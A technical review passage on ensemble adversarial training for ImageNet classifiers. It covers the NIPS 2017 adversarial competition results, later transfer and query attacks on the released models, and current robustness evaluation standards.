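| Inception ResNet v2, single-step adversarial training | 19.8 | 34.5 | 14.7 |
| IncRes-v2-ens | 20.2 | 27.0 | 6.8 |

Ensemble training roughly halved the error that the worst attack added, compared with ordinary single-step adversarial training. It raised the error on clean images by about two percentage points for Inception v3 and by less than one for Inception ResNet v2.

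The extra source in ens4 made little difference to transfer attacks. With 10,000 images, each error rate has a standard error of about half a point, so the 0.6-point difference between ens3 and ens4 could be chance. Against white-box Step-LL, however, ens4 had an error rate of 43.3%, compared with 30.0% for ens3 and 26.6% for the network trained only on its own perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues attributed the higher error rate to the smaller share of its own perturbations that ens4 saw in training. The increase is partly good news, because a white-box attack should be stronger than transfer attacks when gradients are informative. This was again the case on ens4, whereas on ens3 the white-box attack was still weaker.

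FGSM transferred best. Iterative attacks and R+Step-LL did less damage, and attacking all three holdouts together was no more effective than attacking them one at a time. Tramèr and colleagues also found that ens3 withstood perturbations computed on ens4. These findings suggested that an attacker without access to the model's parameters would gain little from more steps or more source networks, but the competition soon gave reasons to doubt this.

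The holdouts are a fair test of whether robustness carries over to new source networks, though not to very unfamiliar ones. Inception v4 is a successor to Inception v3, and the 101-layer ResNet v2 is a deeper version of a network that supplied training perturbations to ens3 and ens4. The holdouts also learned from the same training images as the targets, which makes the test more demanding because a real attacker might not have those images.

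A worst case over 20 attacks is also different from a worst case over the ball. Write A for the list of attacks, a(x) for the image that attack a makes from x, and h for the network. Then

$$\max_{a \in A} P\left[h(a(x)) \ne y\right] \;\le\; P\left[\exists\, a \in A : h(a(x)) \ne y\right] \;\le\; P\left[\exists\, x' : \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,\; h(x') \ne y\right]$$

The left side is the figure in the table. The middle counts an image as an error if any attack on the list fools the network. If two attacks each cause errors on 30% of the images, the middle is between 30% and 60%, depending on how much those errors overlap. The right side counts an image as an error if any point in the ball fools the network, including points that no attack on the list would find. The 27.0% for IncRes-v2-ens is therefore a lower bound on its error within the ball, and a better attack can only raise that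 bound.

### Counting adversarial directions

Tramèr and colleagues counted perpendicular adversarial perturbations on the standard Inception v3 and ens3 as well as on the adversarially trained Inception v3. We can make four perpendicular perturbations from the FGSM perturbation by dividing the pixel values into groups of four and, for each new perturbation, flipping the sign on a different member of every group. Each perturbation follows the gradient on three quarters of the values and opposes it on one quarter, so if the loss were linear, each would raise it about half as much as FGSM does.

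With g for the gradient and r₁ to r_k for the k perturbations, each of full size epsilon, their construction gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[g^\top r_i\right] = \frac{\epsilon \, \|g\|_1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

FGSM would reach the full ε‖g‖₁. For k = 100, each perturbation follows the gradient on 55% of the pixel values and opposes it on 45%, so it has a tenth of FGSM's effect. Tramèr and colleagues prove that k perpendicular perturbations of this kind cannot all follow the signs of the gradient more closely. So when an image has 100 adversarial directions, perturbations that follow the gradient only very weakly are enough to fool the network.

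On the standard Inception v3, 30% of the images had more than 50 adversarial directions, but on ens3 only a small fraction had large numbers of them.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that ens3 is more robust, and this is true for attacks that compute one gradient at the original image. But white-box iterative attacks still fooled ens3 about as often as they fooled the earlier network, so there must be adversarial images close to many of the originals for which the search found few or none.

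### Results on MNIST

On MNIST the budget was 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues used four architectures. A, B and C are convolutional, and D is a fully connected network with four hidden layers. They trained each in three ways, using ordinary single-step adversarial training, one fixed source of the same architecture, or three fixed sources of different architectures. They tested the trained models with FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD attacks computed on networks of all four architectures, which they retrained from new random seeds to keep the test separate from the training. The separation was weaker than on ImageNet because most of the test architectures had also supplied training perturbations.

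The table gives the highest error rate over these 12 transfer attacks in percent, with the average in brackets.

| Architecture | Single-step adversarial training | Ensemble, one source | Ensemble, three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.8 (7.7) | 6.6 (5.2) | 6.5 (4.3) |
| B | 8.9 (5.5) | 6.8 (5.3) | 8.8 (5.1) |
| C | 29.3 (18.7) | 17.2 (10.7) | 14.5 (8.4) |
| D | 32.5 (23.5) | 38.6 (28.0) | 29.8 (15.6) |

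Architecture C improved most. B improved little, and it already had input dropout, which limits gradient masking. For D, ensemble training with one source made the network worse against the strongest attack and on average. Tramèr and colleagues had found D to be nearly linear, and so less prone to masking than the others. This may explain why a single source did not help, but not why the error rose by six points. With three sources, D's average error fell to 15.6%, so the variety of sources mattered more here than in the comparison of ens3 and ens4. Each figure comes from one trained network, so part of the difference may be due to the random seed.

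Tramèr and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from MNIST results. In an average digit, over 80% of the pixels are fully black or white, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 removes most of a perturbation of up to 0.3. When they rounded the inputs to a network without adversarial training, its error rate under white-box I-FGSM was at most 11.4%, similar to that of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

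The rounding trick depends on the norm ball. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees before running I-FGSM, accuracy dropped to 65% for both the rounding network and the PGD-trained network, although rotation alone caused errors on fewer than 5% of the digits. When they also flipped five random pixels, accuracy fell below 50%. They report no such test for their ensemble-trained networks, so applying this result to ensemble adversarial training is an inference.

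### The rules of the competition

All the attacks described so far came from the designers of the defence. The competition at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, brought in outside attackers who wanted the defences to fail, although Alexey Kurakin, who had co-written "Ensemble Adversarial Training", helped to organize it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how it worked.

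Teams submitted programs to three tracks: untargeted attacks, targeted attacks (which aim for a particular wrong label) and defences. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The organizers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images with ImageNet labels, and then ran every defence on the altered images. For each batch of 100 images, they drew the budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 levels out of 255, and they projected every altered image back into the L-infinity ball of that radius. An attack had 500 seconds per batch and could not query the defences.

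A defence d scored its average accuracy over all attacks in the set A and all N images:

$$\mathrm{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left[\,d(a(x_k)) = y_k\,\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. After the competition, the organizers also computed a worst-case score, the accuracy of each defence against the attack that hurt it most:

$$\mathrm{worst}(d) = \min_{a \in A} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left[\,d(a(x_k)) = y_k\,\right]$$

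A defence's average score can be much higher than its accuracy against the strongest attack. The organizers dropped any attack that failed on some images, and judging by the raw scores, 145 of the 156 counted. If one attack out of 145 cuts a defence's accuracy from 95% to 12%, the defence's score falls by only 0.6 points. Many of the attacks were also weak. Plain FGSM, a baseline supplied by the organizers, fooled the defences 34.6% of the time and still ranked 44th among the untargeted attacks.

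### From first place to fifty-sixth

Tramèr and colleagues' IncRes-v2-ens was one of the baseline defences. In the first development round, a trial run on 1,000 public images, it came first among 70 submissions, scoring 95.3% against 89.9% for the next defence. The images were deliberately easy, and the network classified 97.9% of them correctly without any attack, so the attacks in that round lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.6 points.

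Tramèr and colleagues then published the network's parameters, which let other teams compute white-box attacks on it and build their own defences from it. A majority of the final submissions were built from it. The table shows the final results, in percent, for the released network and four defences that used ensemble-trained models.

| Team | Rank | Defence | Score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
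| TSAIL | 1 | Four networks, two of them ensemble-trained, each behind a denoiser | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| iyswim | 2 | IncRes-v2-ens behind random resizing and padding | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| erko | 4 | Adversarially trained networks, including the three released models, behind a median filter | 91.2 | 29.2 |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | IncRes-v2-ens behind a random perturbation | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| Baseline | 56 | IncRes-v2-ens alone | 77.3 | 1.9 |

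The released network's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 77.3%, and at least one attack reduced it to 1.9%. The images and attacks had changed since the first round, so the drop does not measure the effect of publication alone. But the leading attack teams computed their perturbations on the released network, among others, and an accuracy of 1.9% is what one would expect under a white-box attack.

Moraes had the best worst-case accuracy of all 107 defences, using the same network but randomly changing the image before the network received it. The winner had a higher average but did far worse against its most damaging attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that defences built on ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case. This is true of Moraes's entry, but the winner also contained two ensemble-trained networks. The network alone had one of the lowest worst-case scores that the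 organizers list, so what was done to the image beforehand evidently mattered a great deal.

Team erko's tests help explain why. Its only member, Yerkebulan Berdibekov, put a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a 2-by-2 window, in front of various networks and attacked them at a budget of 16 levels. When he computed the perturbations on four adversarially trained networks, including IncRes-v2-ens, IncRes-v2-ens misclassified 94.4% of all attacked images without the filter and 30.6% with it. When he computed them on seven undefended networks, it misclassified 23.8% without the filter and 30.6% with it, so the filter did slight harm. The filter seems to have helped by disrupting perturbations that closely fitted the unfiltered network. The attack did not account for the filter, and an attacker who knew of it could have included it in the gradient computation.

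Moraes's 53.6% has the same weakness. It is his accuracy against attackers who could not see or query his defence, and it does not measure how accurate the defence would have been against an attack designed for it.

Team iyswim did test attackers who knew about its defence. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes the defence, which enlarges each image by a random amount and randomly pads it with black pixels, giving 12,528 possible versions. The tests used only images that all the team's networks had classified correctly. Against an iterative attack that did not account for the randomization, IncRes-v2-ens with the defence kept 98.8% accuracy. When the attack had to succeed on 21 of the possible versions at once, accuracy fell to 86.1%, on a smaller sample of 500 images. The defence held up fairly well, but its designers chose both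 the attack and the 21 versions.

In their figures for the bare IncRes-v2-ens, accuracy under white-box FGSM, a single-step attack, rose with the attack budget, from 84.4% at 2 levels to 87.4% at 5 and 90.2% at 10. An attacker with a larger budget can always use less of it, so worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget. FGSM at 10 levels must therefore have missed adversarial images that it had found at 2, and the 90.2% overstates the network's robustness.

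The winning team also retested an ensemble-trained Inception v3, for comparison with its own denoiser. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) reports that the network's error rate is 23.1% on clean images, close to that of ens3. At 16 levels, the error rate rises to 38.0% on images attacked through Inception v4 and 42.0% on images attacked through a standard Inception v3, averaged over FGSM and a four-step iterative attack. Both figures exceed the 34.0% and 33.4% that Tramèr and colleagues give as the worst of 20 attacks on ens3 and ens4, although one of the source networks was of a kind they had used in training. Differences in the test images and attack details may account for part of the gap, but the comparison also illustrates that a worst-case error rate depends on which attacks are tested.

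### What the attackers did

TSAIL also won both attack tracks, with a method that Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe. An ordinary iterative attack follows the gradient at each step and can end up exploiting quirks of its source network, so its perturbations transfer badly. Dong and colleagues instead keep a running sum of gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

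Dividing by the L1 norm gives each step's gradient the same overall size, and μ sets how much earlier gradients count. In the competition, μ was 1 and the attack took 10 steps, so a budget of 16 levels allowed 1.6 levels per step. The change to a pixel reverses direction only when the new gradient outweighs the sum of the old ones, which keeps the attack from following every local irregularity.

The next table shows how often, in percent, three attacks fooled the released models. Dong and colleagues computed the attacks on a standard Inception ResNet v2.

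| Attack | ens3 | ens4 | IncRes-v2-ens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 13.1 | 12.1 | 7.5 |
| I-FGSM | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 26.1 | 20.9 | 15.7 |

The targets must have classified most of these images correctly before the attack, because all three success rates for IncRes-v2-ens are below its ordinary clean error of 20.2%. In the top two rows, FGSM transfers better than the iterative attack, as Tramèr and colleagues also found. With momentum added, the iterative attack succeeded roughly twice as often as FGSM, using one undefended source network and no knowledge of the target's parameters.

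For the competition, TSAIL computed its untargeted attack on eight networks at once by averaging their class scores before taking the gradient. The eight included all three released ensemble-trained models. The attack fooled the submitted defences 78.2% of the time on average, but the most resistant one only 13.6% of the time. When *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reproduced the top defences and the baselines, the average success rates were 66.4% for TSAIL's winning attack and 73.0% for a newer variant.

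Team iwiwi, which placed fourth in the untargeted track, trained a neural network to turn a clean image into an adversarial one in a single pass. The team trained it to fool eight classifiers, again including the three released models, and gave it the gradients of IncRes-v2-ens as an additional input. They chose this model because it was the strongest publicly available defence model at the time.

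Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, reported separate success rates for the released models. His attack takes repeated gradient steps on several networks together and applies small random perspective changes to the image before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation does not depend on exact pixel positions. He ran it at 16 levels on 18,000 ImageNet images that the standard Inception v3 had classified correctly. It succeeded on 87.36% of them against IncRes-v2-ens, 62.76% against ens3 and 58.11% against ens4. An undefended Inception v4 misclassified 91.69%.

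These percentages come from different kinds of attack. Huang computed the perturbations on seven networks, including IncRes-v2-ens, so its 87.36% is a white-box result. He held out ens3, ens4 and Inception v4, so their figures are transfer results. Kurakin and colleagues mark this distinction in their report, but it is easy to miss when someone quotes the three numbers together.

The transfer results still leave a large gap to the original experiments. An error rate of 34.0% for ens3, with a clean error of 23.6%, corresponds to a success rate of

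$$1 - \frac{66.0}{76.4} \approx 13.6\%$$

among images that ens3 had classified correctly, if the others stay wrong. For ens4 the figure is 12.1%. Huang's rates are more than four times as high. His denominator is slightly different, since ens3 may already have mislabelled some images that Inception v3 got right. Yet even if all of ens3's clean errors fell among those images, they would make up only about 30% of them, which is less than half of the 62.76%.

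Huang's attack used more source networks and more carefully chosen steps than the attacks of Tramèr and colleagues, and it added random changes of perspective. Two of its seven sources had also undergone adversarial training. His figures don't separate the effects of these changes. Tramèr and colleagues had tried an ensemble of sources and an ensemble-trained source separately and found neither dangerous, so Huang's attack was probably stronger because it combined the two or because it searched better.

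## Later tests with norm-bounded attacks

The competition showed that the released models were weaker than the original experiments suggested, but it did not establish how weak they are inside the norm ball. This also matters for attacks outside the ball, because we learn little from a rotation fooling a network if an attacker can already fool it on nearly every image by changing each pixel by at most 16 levels. Since 2017, researchers have attacked the released models with full access, with queries and by transfer, and the robustness they found depends heavily on the attacker's access.

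### White-box attacks and a comparison with input transformations

Tramèr and colleagues had already found that white-box iterative attacks fooled their networks about as often as the earlier Inception v3. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, measured this on the released IncRes-v2-ens with several attacks, including DeepFool. DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear near the image and steps straight towards the nearest point where the label would change. With two classes, let h(x) be a score that is positive for one label and negative for the other. Each step is

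$$x^{t+1} = x^t - s\,\frac{h(x^t)}{\|\nabla h(x^t)\|_2^2}\,\nabla h(x^t)$$

If h(x) = 2, s = 1 and the gradient has length 4, then the step has length 2/4 = 0.5. This step would bring a linear network's score to exactly zero. A real network is not linear, so the attack repeats the step from the new image. Guo and colleagues ran five steps and increased s to get larger perturbations.

They compared the network with three defences of their own, which alter each image before a ResNet-50 classifies it. Cropping averages the predictions for 30 random crops. Total variance minimization discards a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the smoothest image that fits the rest. Quilting rebuilds the image from small patches of clean training images. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent. CW-L2, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest L2 change that alters the predicted label.

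| Attack | IncRes-v2-ens | Cropping | Total variance minimization | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 65.41 | 66.29 | 69.66 |
| FGSM | 69.15 | 49.52 | 31.37 | 39.55 |
| I-FGSM | 5.07 | 43.89 | 40.99 | 33.22 |
| DeepFool | 1.84 | 44.92 | 44.69 | 34.54 |
| CW-L2 | 22.23 | 41.06 | 48.41 | 30.51 |

IncRes-v2-ens did best against FGSM, which resembles the attack it trained on, but lost nearly all of its accuracy under I-FGSM and DeepFool. Combining the three transformations raised their accuracy under DeepFool to 51.51%, compared with 1.84% for IncRes-v2-ens.

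This test was unequal, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker knew everything about IncRes-v2-ens, but when attacking the transformation defences, the attacker knew only the ResNet-50 and not the transformations applied to the image beforehand. The 51.51% is therefore comparable to the competition scores of defences that put a filter in front of a network. An attacker who knows about a random transformation can average the gradient over many random versions of it, and replace a step that has no gradient with a smooth approximation.

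Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed attacks of this kind in 2018. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) cites that work and lists both the input transformations and ensemble adversarial training among the defences that are not robust to white-box attacks. The paper's transfer attack, which was not adapted to any defence, fooled total variance minimization on 79.8% of images and JPEG compression, which Guo and colleagues had also tested, on 83.4%. The comparison with DeepFool therefore shows how weak IncRes-v2-ens is without showing that the transformations are strong.

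The attacks of Guo and colleagues also did not stay within the L-infinity ball used in the original experiments. They aimed for an average L2 change of 6% of the image's L2 norm. For an image whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, this is a typical change of 0.03 per pixel, or about 8 levels out of 255. That is about half the L2 size of a perturbation that changes every pixel by 16 levels, but DeepFool could still change some pixels by more than 16 levels. A query attack on ens4 tested the model within the L-infinity ball.

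### A query attack on ens4

Li and Chen (2020), in *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks*, attacked ens4 using only the class scores that it returns. Their attack tries to lower

$$L(x, x+\delta) = \max\left(0,\; f(x+\delta)_y - \max_{k \ne y} f(x+\delta)_k\right) + \lambda\, d(x, x+\delta)$$

Here f(x)_k is the score of class k, and y is the label the network gave the original image. The first term is that label's lead over the highest-scoring other class, and it reaches zero when the label is about to change. The second term penalizes visible distortion, weighted by λ.

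The attack keeps a table of probabilities for each pixel, which say how likely the noise there is to be −ε, 0 or +ε. It works as follows:

1. All three values start with the same probability.
2. The attacker takes the best noise found so far, draws new values for 1% of the pixels and sends the resulting image to the network.
3. If the loss is lower than the previous best, the values just drawn become more likely. If it is higher, they become less likely.
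4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the label changes or the queries run out.

Li and Chen ran this attack on 10,000 ImageNet images with at most 10,000 queries per image. Their epsilon was 0.0625, the same as the 16/256 used by Tramèr and colleagues. The accuracy of ens4 fell from 73.4% to 1.8%, so the attack succeeded on about 97.5% of the images that ens4 had classified correctly. The accuracy of an undefended Inception v3 fell from 75.8% to 0.8%, an attack success rate of about 98.9%.

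The perturbations on ens4 were only slightly more visible. The table gives three measures of distortion, all of them lower when the altered image looks more like the original.

| Measure | What it compares | Undefended Inception v3 | ens4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − SSIM | Local structure of the images | 0.096 | 0.103 |
| LPIPS | Internal activations of a network | 0.149 | 0.154 |
| CIEDE2000 | Perceived colour | 0.862 | 0.979 |

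This result is better evidence than the white-box tests of whether the ball contains adversarial images. The attack never uses the target's gradients, so gradient masking cannot interfere with it. A white-box attacker could run the same search and find the same images, so the accuracy of ens4 against the best white-box attack at 16/256 is also at most 1.8%.

However, ten thousand queries is a lot, and a service could limit the number of queries or return only a label. Tramèr and colleagues had claimed robustness to transfer attacks, which need no queries at all. Li and Chen's result does not contradict that claim, since a network can have adversarial images in almost every ball even if transfer attacks rarely find them.

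### Why newer perturbations transfer better

A transfer attack fails when its perturbation depends too closely on the network that produced it. *Admix* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) uses an analogy from earlier work between computing an adversarial image and training a network. The image's pixels correspond to the network's parameters, and fooling an unseen network corresponds to classifying unseen data. By this analogy, an iterative attack on one network overfits to it, and the usual remedies for overfitting should help. Most improvements to transfer attacks since 2017 can be described as such remedies.

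**Momentum.** The attack that won the competition adds up the gradients of all previous steps, so a direction that appears at only one point has little influence. The attack in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) also uses gradients from points that it never visits. At each step, it computes the gradient at 11 points along the direction of the previous step's gradient and adds their average to the running sum.

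With **input diversity**, the attacker sometimes enlarges the image by a random amount and pads it to a fixed size before computing a gradient. In the *Admix* experiments, images 299 pixels square were enlarged to up to 329 pixels square and padded to 330. The same part of the picture therefore reaches different network inputs at different steps, so the gradients consistently reinforce perturbations that work at many positions and sizes rather than those that work only at one exact position.

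**Translation-invariant gradients.** Dong, Pang and colleagues looked for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image at once. If the shifts go up to 7 pixels in each direction, there are 15 × 15 = 225 copies, and computing a gradient for each would be slow. They assume that a small shift hardly changes the network's gradient except by moving it. The gradient for all the copies together is then approximately a blurred version of a single gradient:

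$$\nabla_x \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, L(\theta, T_{ij}(x), y) \;\approx\; W * \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

T_ij shifts the image by i and j pixels, w_ij is the weight of that shift, and W is the grid of weights. The star stands for convolution, which replaces each value of the gradient with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have gradients of 5, −1 and 4. An ordinary attack would darken the middle pixel and brighten the other two. With equal weights, the average is about 2.7, so the blurred attack brightens the middle pixel as well. This smooths out the finest detail in the perturbation.

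The reason for blurring is specific to defended networks. Dong and colleagues plotted which parts of a picture influenced the predictions of several networks. The undefended networks relied on similar regions, while the defended ones, including an ensemble-trained model, relied on different regions. An attack fitted exactly to the regions an undefended source uses would then miss those a defended target uses, and blurring makes the fit less exact. The maps are only illustrations, but results in *Admix* support the argument. With Inception v3 as the source, input diversity fooled an undefended Inception v4 more often than blurring did (64.3% compared with 48.8%), but blurring fooled ens3 more often (24.8% compared with 19.9%).

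**Mixing.** Wang, He and colleagues add a faint copy of a different picture before computing the gradient:

$$\tilde{x} = \gamma\,(x + \eta\, x')$$

Here x' is a random image from another class, η is 0.2, and γ takes the values 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. A pixel of value 100 mixed with one of value 200 becomes 140, and the darker copies have values of 70, 35 and so on. With three choices of x' and five values of γ, each step averages 15 gradients. The attacker uses the mixed images only to find a direction, so x' is not mixed into the final adversarial image, which stays inside the norm ball.

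The attack keeps the original label for the mixed picture, unlike mixup, a training technique that blends two images on equal terms and blends their labels too. When Wang, He and colleagues used plain mixup in the attack, its success on the source network dropped from 100% to 71.8%, and its success on ens3 barely changed (13.5% compared with 13.1%). They suggest that adding a small amount of another class moves the image closer to the boundary between classes, where the gradient is a better guide. As evidence, they report that pasting in a patch of another image, which need not move the original closer to the boundary, transferred less well. This is consistent with their explanation but does not test it directly.

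**Several sources.** In the analogy with training, attacking several networks at once, as TSAIL did in the competition, corresponds to collecting more data.

All of these methods can be combined. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks*, replace the sign function in the update because it gives a pixel with a tiny gradient the same step as one with a large gradient. They sort the gradient values into 64 groups by size and give larger steps to the groups with larger values, keeping the average step the same. This raises the perturbation's cosine similarity to the true gradient from 0.64 to 0.84. They report an average gain of 12.8 percentage points in success rate on adversarially trained defences.

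### Success rates on the released models

The table shows the success rates, in percent, of transfer attacks on the three released models. Every attack used an L-infinity budget of 16 levels out of 255. "Four networks" means undefended versions of Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and a ResNet v2. The ResNet v2 had 152 layers in the 2019 study and 101 in the other two.

| Study | Attack | Source | ens3 | ens4 | IncRes-v2-ens |
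|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Momentum | Inception v3 | 20.5 | 17.4 | 9.5 |
| | Input diversity | Inception v3 | 24.2 | 24.3 | 13.0 |
| | Input diversity, blurring | Inception v3 | 46.9 | 47.1 | 37.4 |
| | Momentum | Four networks | 50.5 | 48.3 | 32.8 |
| | Input diversity, blurring | Four networks | 84.8 | 82.7 | 78.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, *Admix* | Mixing | Inception v3 | 39.0 | 39.2 | 19.2 |
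| | Mixing, input diversity, blurring | Inception v3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 52.4 |
| | Mixing, input diversity, blurring | Four networks | 93.9 | 92.3 | 90.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, enhanced momentum | I-FGSM | Inception v3 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| | Momentum | Inception v3 | 13.4 | 13.7 | 6.5 |
| | Enhanced momentum | Inception v3 | 20.3 | 19.9 | 10.9 |
| | Enhanced momentum, input diversity, blurring, darker copies | Inception v3 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 60.4 |
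| | Enhanced momentum, input diversity, blurring, darker copies | Four networks | 97.4 | 96.1 | 94.1 |

All three studies count every misclassified image out of 1,000, so the rates include any images the model got wrong before the attack. The enhanced-momentum study can't have had many of these, because IncRes-v2-ens misclassified only 2.5% of its images under I-FGSM. The studies also used different images. Under the same momentum attack from Inception v3, ens3 misclassified 20.5% of the images in one study and 13.4% in another, so small differences between studies aren't meaningful.

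The two 2021 studies are easier to compare with each other because they share a baseline. In both, an attack combining input diversity, blurring and darker copies with ordinary momentum fooled ens3 on 65.2% of the images. One study raised this to 72.2% by adding mixing, and the other raised it to 78.9% by using enhanced momentum.

These results help explain Huang's success in the competition, where several improvements were combined. In the enhanced-momentum study, a single step transferred better than many when the attack used one source, as Tramèr and colleagues had also found. FGSM fooled ens3 on 10.2% of the images and I-FGSM on 4.6%. With four sources, I-FGSM did better, at 19.1% compared with 15.8% for FGSM. Extra sources helped the momentum attack even more, raising its rate from 13.4% to 39.7%. Tramèr and colleagues had found no benefit from attacking their three holdout networks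 together. The difference may come from the choice of networks or from how they combined them.

The success of an attack that uses a single source model also depends on which model it uses. In Dong and colleagues' tests, input diversity with blurring fooled IncRes-v2-ens on 37.4% of the images with Inception v3 as the source, and on 59.5% with an undefended Inception ResNet v2, which has the same architecture as the target. Matching architectures cannot fully explain this difference, because Inception ResNet v2 was also the better source against ens3 and ens4, which are Inception v3 networks.

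None of these attacks used an ensemble-trained network as a source, unlike the strongest entries in the competition. Two of the four source networks also had architectures that had supplied training perturbations to ens4. This should have helped the defence if training on perturbations from an Inception v3 gave general protection against that architecture. The network seems to have learned to resist only the kind of perturbation that a single step produces on those sources.

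The competition's other defences did no better. The four-network attack of Dong and colleagues fooled TSAIL's winning denoiser on 82.6% of the images and iyswim's random resizing on 81.4%. The only defence in *Admix* that did better uses an adversarially trained network to label many noisy copies of an image, then takes the most frequent label. The strongest attack in that paper fooled it on 51.4% of the images, compared with at least 90.0% for the released models. Some of these may be errors the defence would make even without an attack, but *Admix* does not report its accuracy on clean images.

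### What remains of the 2017 claim

Tramèr and colleagues claimed that their method makes networks more robust to transfer attacks. Networks trained this way have been more robust than undefended ones whenever the attacker used a single source model. The clearest evidence comes from the enhanced-momentum study, which tested two networks with the same architecture, the undefended Inception ResNet v2 and the defended IncRes-v2-ens. The momentum attack from Inception v3 fooled the undefended network on 42.0% of the images and the defended one on 6.5%, so ensemble adversarial training was associated with an 85% lower success rate. The strongest attack from the same source fooled them on 92.6% and 60.4% of the images, a reduction of 35%.

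The claim has not held up in absolute terms. With four public networks and a perturbation budget of 16 levels, an attacker can fool all three released models on more than 94% of the images without querying the models or knowing their parameters. The original worst-case error rate for IncRes-v2-ens was 27.0%, a lower bound that newer attacks have raised substantially.

If an attacker succeeds outside the norm ball by using the target's gradients or scores to search for a damaging rotation or tint, that success is weak evidence about the limits of the method's protection, because the same attacker could already succeed inside the ball. Tests are more informative when they use changes that were not fitted to the target, or that were transferred from one source model. The released models resist many small pixel changes in those settings, so testing whether that resistance extends to other changes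 is reasonable.

### Current evaluation standards

Researchers now expect defences to resist more than transfer attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice of ranking defences on RobustBench by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks at one budget. Different attacks fail on different images, so running several gives a more reliable estimate of robustness than running one. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the highest error rate of any single attack.

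Scionis and colleagues consider even this practice insufficient. They argue that researchers should report accuracy over a whole range of budgets, which gives a robustness curve:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[\,d(x_k) > \epsilon\,\right]$$

Here d(x_k) is the size of the smallest perturbation found that fools the network on image x_k, or zero if the network already misclassifies the image. The bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A better attack finds smaller perturbations, so it can only lower the curve.

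Two defences can swap ranks when the perturbation budget changes. When Scionis and colleagues moved the L-infinity budget away from the RobustBench value on ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places in the ranking. They also object that AutoAttack doesn't show how close it comes to the worst case, and that users can't trade the accuracy of its estimate against computation.

Their alternative starts from a large pool of attacks that each search for the smallest damaging perturbation, and selects a combination that comes close to the pool's best results within a fixed number of passes through the network. They tested the combinations on 13 defences not used in the selection. With 4,000 passes, their L2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the defences, and their L-infinity combination did so on 10. These attacks are empirical, so the true curve may be lower than any they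 produce.

In Li and Chen's results, ens4's accuracy is 73.4% with no perturbation and at most 1.8% at a budget of 16/256. The competition results make it unlikely that IncRes-v2-ens is robust even to smaller perturbations. Its accuracy against the most damaging attack was 1.9% over batches with budgets chosen at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 levels. If a quarter of the batches had a budget of 4 levels, accuracy on those batches was at most 4 × 1.9 = 7.6%.

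By current standards, the released models have almost no robustness to norm-bounded attacks. An exact comparison with the defences of 2025 and 2026 would require testing them all with the same attacks, images and budgets. But the method was already weaker than another defence against white-box attacks in 2017, when the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy, although on an easier task with ten classes.

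All four of the transfer-attack papers from 2019 and 2021 use the released models as test targets, and *Admix* also places ens3 behind four other defences as the network that makes the final prediction. We can't tell from attack papers whether anyone still trains classifiers this way for practical use. The models were convenient to attack because anyone can download them and they resist simple attacks well enough for a better one to stand out. Attacks on them have reached success rates of up to 97.4%, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

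## Tests with warped and rotated images

Ensemble-trained networks resist simple pixel perturbations computed on other networks. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested whether they also resist attacks that move pixels in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. They ran the same attacks on networks trained with ensemble adversarial training and with two other defences, so their results are the most direct evidence of how the method performs outside the norm ball.

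### How the warping attack works

Their attack, stAdv, gives every pixel i of the new image a displacement (Δu, Δv). The pixel takes its value from the point in the original image that lies this far away. The point usually falls between pixels, so the attack uses bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels:

$$x'_i = \sum_{q \in N(u,v)} x_q \,\left(1 - |u - u_q|\right)\left(1 - |v - v_q|\right)$$

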